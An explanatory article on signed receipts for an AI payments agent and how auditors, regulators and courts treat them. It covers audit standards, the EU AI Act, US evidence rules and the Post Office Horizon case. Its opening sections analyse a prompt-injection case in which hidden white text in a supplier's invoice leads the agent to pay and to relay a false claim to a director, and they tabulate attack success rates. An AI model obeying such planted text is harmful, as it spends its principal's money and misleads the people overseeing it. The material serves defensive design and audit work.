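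David C suggests treating the problem as a case of the confused deputy, in which someone without the authority to do something steers a program that has it. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there, and the system's billing records were in the same directory. A user who wasn't allowed to access those records told the compiler to save its output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records.

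In the company's case, the agent is the deputy. Osterkamp has no authority to spend the company's money, but the agent does. Every check on the treasurer's grant passes, because those checks establish whether the agent may pay Osterkamp, not who persuaded it to. The agent then passed the false claim on to the director. She might have questioned it in an email from Osterkamp, but she had less reason to doubt it when it came from software working for her company.

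Designers could repair Hardy's compiler, for example by making it use the user's permissions for any file the user names. David C argues that language models are "inherently confusable" and that designers should therefore limit the damage. He cites the rule that a model reading an outsider's text should have no more privileges than that outsider. Under this rule, the invoice reader could copy the amount and the invoice number but could not start a payment or change the status of a dispute. Ordinary software would look up the dispute in the company's records. This design would have stopped the Osterkamp payment whether or not anyone noticed the white text.

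### How often do these attacks work?

Developers publish the success rates of prompt-injection attacks in their system cards, and the rates vary widely. VentureBeat reports results for Claude Opus 4.6 and, in a separate article, Opus 4.8. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* covers Claude Opus 5, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) covers GPT-5.6. Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to compare its models with OpenAI's on 72 scenarios, with ten attempts at each.

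| Model and setting | Successful attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, coding | 0% over 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% on one attempt; 78.6% by the 200th, or 57.1% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.8, coding | 7.03% of single attempts; 2.09% with safeguards | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 5, browser | 0% across 129 scenarios | The Decoder |
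| Claude Opus 5, general test by the security firm Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts (Opus 4.8: 5.5%) | The Decoder |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, outside content | 3.77% on average | TechRepublic |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Trajectory Labs test | 5.83% with automatic review; 19.03% with full access | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 5 in auto mode, Trajectory Labs test | 0 of 720 attempts | Anthropic |

These rows do not form a ranking, because the attackers, tasks and safeguards differ.

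The number of attempts matters as much as the model, and a supplier who sends an invoice every week gets about 50 attempts a year. If every attempt on Opus 4.6 had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would succeed within 20 attempts 98% of the time. The reported success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%, so the attack apparently fails in some scenarios however often it is repeated.

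The zero for Claude in the last row is impressive, but even 720 independent attempts would leave room for a true rate of up to about 0.4%, and repeated attempts at the same 72 scenarios provide less evidence than 720 different ones would. The attacks were developed against an older Claude model, and the test used a browser, not a payments system.

The auditor cannot tell from these rates whether white text caused this payment. She is looking at this invoice because it contains a planted claim and the agent repeated that claim to the director, so a low rate is not reassuring in the way it would be for an invoice picked at random.

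### Tracing the influence

To find the white text, the auditor needs the text the agent received, which may differ from what a person sees on the page. David C recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, which could include the model's full input, output and tool calls. Farley and Toraman keep such material out of receipts, so the vendor would have to store it separately and put its hash in the receipt before the payment goes out. Each piece of text also needs a note of who wrote it and how it reached the agent.

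How much this helps depends on the route the influence took:

| Route | Can the auditor find it? |
|---|---|
| Hidden text in an invoice | Yes, if the vendor kept the text that the agent received |
| A web page that has since changed | Only if someone saved a copy, since a hash does not contain the words |
| A note in the agent's memory, copied from an email weeks ago | Only if the note still carries its origin |
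| A summary written by a second agent | Only with the second agent's inputs, because the log may name that agent as the author |
| Persuasive wording with no instruction in it | She can read it, but may not be able to separate manipulation from ordinary information |
| Something in the model's training | Not from the records of this payment |

Farley's format lets the issuer mark "provenance" as "satisfied". That would be accurate for this invoice, because it came from Osterkamp, but a correct record of origin does not make the text trustworthy.

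Finding the white text doesn't prove that it caused the payment, either. As with the Lindner invoice, someone would have to rerun the agent, this time with only the white text removed. If the agent pays about as often without it, the company should look for another explanation, such as a mistake in its own dispute records.

David C points out that attackers are likely to need several tries, so failed calls may also reveal an attack early. If the gateway refused two odd requests in February, both just after the agent read Osterkamp's invoices, the refusal receipts would be more useful to the auditor than the payment receipt.

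If she finds nothing, she can report that she found no outside influence in the records she examined. Toraman does not claim that the inputs recorded in his format are complete, so text that influenced the agent may be missing.

### Three accounts of freedom

Even if the auditor could rule out every planted instruction, whether the agent chose freely would depend on what "freely" means, and philosophers also disagree about this for people.

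On one account, a person acts freely if nobody coerces her. In "Coercion" (1969), Robert Nozick analysed coercion mainly in terms of threats, which make refusing worse for a person than it would have been in the normal course of events. To apply this to the director, the auditor would need to know what the director's manager said, what would otherwise have happened to the director, and whether she signed because of the threat. For the agent, the auditor would first have to settle whether it has anything to lose. If it doesn't, nobody can threaten it in Nozick's sense. In any case, the white text is closer to deception than to a threat.

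A second account bases responsibility on how someone responds to reasons. In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an action if it comes from their own decision-making mechanism and that mechanism responds suitably to reasons. Roughly, it must recognise reasons in an understandable pattern, and there must be some circumstances in which it would act on a good reason to do otherwise. Testing this means asking what would happen in other cases, such as whether the director would have refused if the request had mentioned the faulty gears, or whether the agent would have held the payment if the dispute file had said "open" in large letters. Reruns can answer the question about the agent better, since nobody can put the director back at 17:42 with no memory of what followed. But someone would also have to decide which mechanism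 is the agent's own, which could be the model alone or the model together with the vendor's instructions.

The third account requires that the person could have done otherwise. Peter van Inwagen argues in *An Essay on Free Will* (1983) that if the distant past and the laws of nature determine everything we do, then none of it is up to us. Others reply that it is enough that the person would have acted differently had she chosen to. To test van Inwagen's version, an investigator would have to repeat the moment with exactly the same past and see whether something else could happen, which is impossible with a person.

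Repeating the decision looks easier with a language model, because the vendor can supply the same input again. Software usually picks each word partly at random, so the agent might pay in 88 of 100 runs and decline in the other 12. In one sense, then, it could have done otherwise. But a roulette wheel could also have landed differently, and few people would call it free. If the vendor removes the randomness and gets the same output every time, that doesn't show the action was unfree, since many philosophers think a person can act freely even if earlier events determine everything.

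A receipt describes one action in the circumstances that actually held. On each of these accounts, whether an action was freely chosen depends partly on what would have happened in other circumstances, so even a perfectly accurate record of a payment would not show whether the agent chose it freely.

### A receipt labelled "agent refusal"

On 31 March, the agent declines to pay another Osterkamp invoice, this time for €6,000. The gateway issues a receipt with Farley's label "agent-refusal". It is tempting to read this as a record of the agent making a choice. Several quite different events could have led to the same label:

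- The model compared the invoice with the dispute file and wrote that it would not pay.
- The vendor's instructions told the agent never to pay a disputed invoice.
- A separate safety filter stopped the model, and the software recorded this as the agent's refusal.
- A rival supplier had planted text telling the agent to reject Osterkamp's invoices.
- The model would have paid in most runs and happened to decline in this one.

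The rival's text would make the agent a confused deputy again, although this time no money moved and probably nobody would investigate. The vendor's standing instruction is harder to classify, because an employee who follows company policy can still be acting freely, and people would disagree about whether the same is true of the agent.

The gateway would also have blocked this payment, because it is above the €5,000 limit. Harry Frankfurt described a similar situation in 1969. A man decides to do something, unaware that someone else would have forced him to do it if he had shown any sign of deciding differently. Frankfurt argued that the man is responsible for what he did, even though he could not have avoided it. If Frankfurt is right, the refusal can still be the agent's own despite the gateway's limit. If a free choice requires the ability to do otherwise, the auditor has to decide whether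 the relevant alternative was paying Osterkamp, which the gateway would have prevented, or asking to pay, which it would not have prevented.

Rerunning the agent with different facts would help test whether its action counts as a choice on the reasons-based account. If the agent declines the invoice while the dispute is open and pays once it is over, its refusals follow a relevant reason. Declining every invoice that contains the word "gears" would not meet that standard. Some philosophers would accept the first pattern as a kind of choice. Others would say that choosing also requires consciousness, or beliefs and desires of one's own, and it is disputed whether AI systems have any of these.

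The vendor can record what its software observed without taking a position on whether the agent chose anything. For example, the auditor can check the statement "The model's output contained a refusal, and the agent sent no payment order" against the saved output and the gateway's log.

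## How do auditors, regulators and courts treat such records?

Early in 2027, the auditor has to give an opinion on the company's 2026 accounts, which include the payment to Brandt. The rules on audit evidence are much older than agent receipts. For companies with shares listed in the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) sets them, and the central one is *AS 1105*. The equivalent international standard, ISA 500, is based on the same ideas.

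Under both, the auditor needs "sufficient appropriate" evidence. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, which depends on relevance and reliability. Toraman calls a receipt "sufficient" when it answers the question someone is asking, which is closer to what auditors mean by "relevant". Riskier items need more evidence, and better evidence needs less support from other sources. But the PCAOB warns that auditors cannot make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same type. If the gateway had loaded an outdated supplier list, 2,000 of its receipts would be no better than one as evidence that the suppliers were on the current list.

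### What auditors test

A company that presents its accounts implicitly makes several assertions about them. The PCAOB groups these into existence or occurrence, completeness, valuation or allocation, rights and obligations, and presentation and disclosure. The international standards also list accuracy. Neither list includes authorisation, since an unauthorised payment can still appear correctly in the accounts. Auditors test authorisation as a control, a procedure that prevents or detects errors. For example, they may inspect records for evidence that the right person approved a payment.

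| Test | Question about the Brandt payment | What receipt 212 contributes | What else the auditor needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Did the company really buy and pay for these tools? | The gateway's record that the bank accepted the order | The bank statement and a delivery note |
| Completeness | Do the accounts include everything the agent paid for? | A place in a numbered chain | The bank's own list of payments |
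| Accuracy | Is €4,800 the right figure? | An amount, or its hash, to compare with the accounts | The order or contract that set the price |
| Authorisation | Did someone with the power to do so permit the payment? | The limits and the gateway's decision | The treasurer's signed grant and the list as it stood on 12 March |
| Rights and obligations | Did the company owe Brandt this money? | An invoice number | The contract and any dispute over the goods |

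Where an auditor starts depends on what she is testing. To check whether recorded payments are real, she picks entries in the accounts and looks for the receipts and bank records behind them. To find payments missing from the accounts, she has to start with records outside the accounts and check whether each payment was entered. She can start from a file of receipts, but this will only find missing payments that have a receipt.

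Receipts make some audit tests less work. The PCAOB allows auditors to examine every item instead of a sample, for instance where they can automate the procedure effectively. A program could compare all 2,000 payments with the €5,000 limit in a few seconds. If the auditor instead examined only the payments above €4,000, she could not project her results onto the smaller ones. Independently repeating the gateway's checks is also a recognised audit procedure, called reperformance.

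### Confirmation from outside

The PCAOB considers evidence generally more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source independent of the company than when it comes from the company alone, and more reliable when the auditor obtains it directly than when she gets it through someone else. A confirmation meets both conditions when a bank answers the auditor's written request and sends the answer straight to her, so the client has no chance to edit it. The bank also keeps its records on different systems, so a fault in the gateway is unlikely to have produced the same error there.

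The German payments company Wirecard shows why it matters how evidence reaches an auditor. In June 2020, its auditor, EY, could not confirm €1.9 billion that was supposedly held in accounts in the Philippines. The two banks named in the documents said that Wirecard was not their client and that the documents were false. A digital signature, checked with a key obtained directly from the bank, would have been much harder to forge than a letter.

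An independent source also has to know the fact in question, and the bank never saw the supplier list. The PCAOB also tells auditors to consider how any restrictions or disclaimers affect the reliability of third-party evidence. The limits Toraman attaches to a receipt, such as making no claim about the outcome, seem to be such disclaimers.

The vendor's own receipts fall in between. The vendor is a separate company, but it runs part of the client's payment process and may have to reimburse a mistake. Kuan, who wrote Halo-record, told Help Net Security that asking a customer to trust a vendor's own logs "breaks the oldest rule in assurance". Auditors have special rules for service providers like this vendor, and often rely on a report by another auditor who has tested the provider's controls.

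Signatures fit best with a recent addition to the US rules. Companies often pass on outside information electronically, as when the treasurer downloads a bank statement and emails it to the auditor. For financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, PCAOB (2025) requires the auditor to do two things with such a file:

1. She must understand where it came from and how the company received, stored and processed it.
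2. She must test whether the company modified it, or test the controls that should prevent this.

If the bank had signed the statement, the auditor could check for herself whether it had been modified. *Evaluating the Reliability of External Information*, PCAOB staff guidance, includes an example in which there is no more than a remote possibility that the company modified the information in a way that made it unreliable. A valid signature made with the bank's key would strongly support a judgement that the possibility is remote. It would not reveal that the treasurer had sent the statement for one account and left out another.

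If sources conflict, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do the further work needed to resolve the inconsistency and to consider what it means for the rest of the audit. She cannot just choose the signed source. If a bank statement shows five payments for a day and the file has only three receipts, she might doubt the file for all other days too.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

Companies that sell logging tools often mention the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on artificial intelligence. Three of its articles deal directly with logs of high-risk systems:

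| Article | Who it binds | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | The provider, who develops the system or has it developed | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation |
| 19 | The provider | Keep the automatic logs under its control for a suitable period of at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise |
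| 26 | The deployer, who uses the system | Monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control on the same terms |

None of these articles requires signatures, hashes or tamper evidence. Article 12 specifies log contents in more detail only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Those logs must record the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who checked the result. Article 15 requires protection against unauthorised outsiders who try to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. A lawyer might argue that this requirement extends to logs, but a vendor that edits its own log is not an unauthorised outsider.

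Sahu acknowledges that the Act prescribes no record format with integrity properties, but also claims that regulation increasingly assumes something stronger than a log the operator can edit. Article 12 gives little support for that claim, since an ordinary unsigned log could satisfy it. Even a perfect chain of receipts could be insufficient under the article, because a receipt covers one attempted action, while the article also concerns events such as a substantial change to the system.

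The treasurer's agent may not be covered, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes screening job applicants and assessing people's creditworthiness, but not paying suppliers. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July also postponed the duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as machinery.

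Even where the Act applies, its six-month minimum retention period is short for an audit. For the Brandt payment, it ends on 12 September 2026, before the financial year ends. Tax and bookkeeping laws usually require companies to keep payment records for years, but those laws may not cover the gateway's log of its decisions. The treasurer should therefore set the retention period in the contract.

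The Act does not require receipts, but a regulator may still prefer signed logs. Providers must give authorities access to the logs on a reasoned request, and an authority that suspects tampering would learn more from a signed chain with outside checkpoints than from an editable file.

### Standards and customers

ISO/IEC 24970, the draft international standard on AI logging, will be voluntary even after publication unless a law or contract adopts it. Following it would not by itself give companies a presumption of compliance with the EU AI Act. They get that presumption only from European standards whose references the Commission has published in the EU's Official Journal.

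Kuan told Help Net Security that AIUC-1, a private standard for certifying AI agents, now requires tamper-evident runtime logging, and that insurers are starting to ask about it. Kuan has a financial interest in such logs, so a buyer should check the current text of the standard, especially its definition of "tamper-evident". A loose definition might allow a hash chain that the vendor can rebuild overnight, which would be of little use to the treasurer.

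For now, customers may have more influence than legislators. Kuan says vendors adopt these logs "because it closes deals". Help Net Security says a Halo-record report does not certify anyone, but it gives an assessor something to check against the AI Act's record-keeping provisions.

### What a court has to decide

If the treasurer sues the vendor, the vendor may offer receipt 212 as evidence. A court then has to decide several things that the word "valid" tends to run together:

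| Issue | Question about receipt 212 | How far a valid signature helps |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Is this the record that the gateway made on 12 March? | A great deal, if the key is the vendor's |
| Admissibility | May the court consider it at all? | Partly, because authenticity is one of several conditions |
| Truth | Was Brandt on the treasurer's list? | Hardly at all |
| Weight | How much should the receipt count against the treasurer's testimony? | Somewhat, depending on who held the key and who could change the software |

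In US federal courts, authenticity is a low hurdle. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party offering an item needs only enough evidence to support a finding that the item is what that party says it is. The vendor could call an engineer to explain how the gateway makes receipts. It could also avoid calling a witness by using one of two rules added in 2017:

- **Rule 902(13)** covers records that an electronic process or system generates. A qualified person certifies in writing that the process produces an accurate result.
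- **Rule 902(14)** covers data copied from a device or file. A qualified person certifies the copy by a process of digital identification, usually by comparing its hash with the original's.

The vendor has to notify the treasurer in advance so that she can challenge the certificate. The qualified person who signs the certificate might be one of the vendor's engineers, in which case the court is again relying on the vendor's word. A matching hash under Rule 902(14) shows that the lawyers copied the file correctly, but the hash would also match if the original were false.

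Furman (2026), the federal judge who chairs the committee that drafts changes to these rules, notes in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* that Rule 902(13) covers authenticity but does not assure reliability. Rule 901 blurs this distinction by allowing a record to be authenticated with evidence that the process behind it "produces an accurate result". *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* discusses the complaint that this wording confuses authenticity with reliability. It also reports a warning from the committee's adviser that abolishing the provision could have unintended consequences for simple machine-generated evidence.

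The vendor may also face a hearsay objection. The hearsay rule restricts the use of statements people made outside court to prove that those statements are true. Courts often hold that a record generated entirely by a machine is not hearsay, because no person made a statement. But if a clerk ticked "confirmed by phone" and the gateway copied the tick into a receipt, the receipt contains a person's statement. The rule has an exception for routine business records, unless the other side shows that their source or circumstances make them untrustworthy. A vendor that signs a receipt for every payment is therefore in a better position than one that writes a report after the treasurer complains.

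Probably no court has yet ruled on a signed receipt for an AI agent's action. Most of the formats date from 2026, and Figuera said in May that nobody had adopted his. Until a court does rule, lawyers have to argue from cases about other computer records.

### Proposed Rule 707

Proposed Rule 707 would regulate AI output that a party presents without an expert witness. Furman's committee was concerned that parties could avoid the reliability test for experts by submitting a program's conclusions directly. The revised draft would require the party to show that the output is based on sufficient data and on reliable methods that were applied reliably. Ordinarily, an expert would have to explain how the system produced the output, and the party would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

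The rule is not in force. On 7 May 2026, the committee decided not to advance it and planned to have technology experts examine the revised draft at its autumn meeting. To go ahead with that draft, the committee will have to publish it for comment again. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years from taking effect. US Courts' *Proposed Rules Amendments Published for Public Comment Until Feb. 15, 2027* lists changes to Evidence Rules 104 and 902, but not Rule 707. The change to Rule 902 concerns the public records of Native American tribes, so it would not affect receipts.

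Most of receipt 212 would probably fall outside Rule 707, because the rule would apply only to output that would count as expert testimony if a person gave it. "The bank accepted the order at 14:05" is not an expert opinion, though a language model's finding that an invoice looked fraudulent might be. Under the draft's explanatory note, courts should ask what records a system keeps, what it deletes and whether anyone can reproduce its output. A vendor with good receipts could answer those questions more easily.

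The committee is also holding a draft rule on deepfakes in reserve. Under the draft, a party who claims that generative AI fabricated an item would first need evidence to support the claim. The other side would then have to prove that the item was more likely than not authentic. Only 15 judges in a survey reported dealing with deepfake issues. The draft would do little about forged receipts, because someone who steals the gateway's key can sign one without using generative AI.

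### European presumptions for signatures, timestamps and ledgers

The EU gives some electronic records a legal advantage under its eIDAS regulation of 2014, which it amended in 2024. A court may not reject an electronic signature solely because it is electronic. If the signature or record also meets the regulation's "qualified" standard, it has a stronger effect:

| Qualified service | Legal effect | Possible use for the treasurer |
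|---|---|---|
| Electronic signature, made by a person | The same effect as a handwritten signature | Her grant of authority to the agent |
| Electronic seal, made by an organisation | A presumption that the data are intact and come from that organisation | The vendor's receipts |
| Timestamp | A presumption that the date and time are accurate and the data intact | Proof that receipt 212 existed by 14:06 |
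| Electronic ledger | A presumption that the entries are intact and in the correct order | The chain of receipts |

If receipt 212 had a qualified timestamp, its time would be presumed correct. The vendor would not have to prove the time, and the treasurer would have to produce evidence that it was wrong.

An Ed25519 key that the vendor generated for its gateway does not meet this standard. A qualified signature or seal needs a certificate from a provider that a national authority has approved, and a certified device to protect the key. A public transparency log is not a qualified ledger unless approved providers run it. The vendor can still submit an ordinary receipt, but has to prove the receipt's origin and integrity in the usual way. None of the presumptions would help the vendor show that Brandt was on the list, or that the ledger contains every payment.

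### The Post Office Horizon case

The British Post Office case shows the danger of trusting protected records too much. In 1999, the Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system now run by Fujitsu, in its branches. When Horizon showed a shortfall, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster, the self-employed person who ran the branch. It also prosecuted hundreds of people for theft, fraud or false accounting.

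In 2007, the High Court ordered Lee Castleton, a former subpostmaster in Bridlington, to pay about £26,000. Castleton, who had no lawyer, had signed the branch's accounts, and the judge put the burden on him to show that they were wrong. The judge concluded that Horizon had been working properly in all material respects.

Fujitsu kept an archive of Horizon transactions separate from the branch accounts. According to witness statements by its staff, Fujitsu computed a checksum, a kind of fingerprint, for each archived file. On retrieval, it recomputed the checksum and looked for gaps in the numbering. These checks could show that a file had not changed since it entered the archive, but not that Horizon had recorded the transactions correctly or who had really entered them.

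Both gaps mattered. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office Ltd (No 6)*, Mr Justice Fraser found that software faults had created false shortfalls in branch accounts many times. He also found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch data without the subpostmaster's knowledge. In the older version of Horizon, some inserted entries could look like the subpostmaster's own. Until 2015, the logs for Fujitsu's most powerful access rights recorded when staff logged on and off, but not what they did.

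An intact record can be wrong, as a fault in the Scottish village of Dalmellington showed in 2015. A subpostmaster pressed a key several times because the screen seemed stuck, and Horizon recorded one £8,000 cash delivery four times, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short. A checksum over those four entries would have been correct. The gateway's signature on receipt 212 is much harder to forge than a checksum, but it would still be valid if the receipt contained an error made before signing.

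The archive could also have helped the defence, since four identical deliveries within minutes are suspicious. But in many of the 39 cases where the Court of Appeal quashed convictions in April 2021, there was no sign that the Post Office had obtained the archived data. The court held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made the trials unfair.

### Presuming that the computer was right

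English law once required more. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, and that it had been working properly or that any fault had not affected the output. Law Gazette reports that the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, concluded that the section "serves no useful purpose". Parliament repealed it in 1999. Bird & Bird's *Computer-Generated Evidence* explains that the Commission gave considerable weight to a 1991 remark that most computer errors are either immediately detectable or come from bad input. The errors in Horizon often were not immediately detectable and did not come from bad input.

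Since the repeal, criminal courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. To rebut this presumption, a defendant needs evidence about the software, which the other side usually has. Subpostmasters eventually obtained such evidence through a High Court case that the Post Office spent more than £100 million fighting, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*.

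The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) asked for views on the presumption. The government did not accept that the presumption had caused the scandal. In a press release, the Ministry blamed deliberate failures to interrogate and disclose the evidence, and argued that changing the presumption could not stop parties from misleading a court. That is partly right, since a prosecutor who hides fault reports could also give false assurances under section 69. But section 69 at least required the prosecution to show that the system worked.

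Members of the House of Lords have pressed for a faster change. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that Baroness Chakrabarti proposed bringing back section 69 in February, then withdrew the amendment while she waited for the government's answer. She returned with a redrafted version in March, and the Conservative peer Lord Keen agreed that the need to remove the presumption was "now clear". Other peers' remarks in Hansard suggest that the government preferred to change the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal cases run, and leave the presumption in place. One of them asked the minister to follow this up in the civil rules, which would matter more to the treasurer.

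According to the Expert Witness Institute (EWI), the ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates, but not evidence that a device merely captures or records. Receipt 212 contains both, because the gateway captured the bank's answer but generated the decision to allow the payment and the running total of €6,900. Under such a reform, a court might have to apply different rules to different fields of the same signed receipt.

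Baroness Kidron asked in March how someone harmed by a computer error could prove it without proper access to the system. The treasurer can deal with part of this problem in advance if her contract entitles her to the gateway's fault reports, its history of software changes, and a log of what the vendor's staff did with privileged access.
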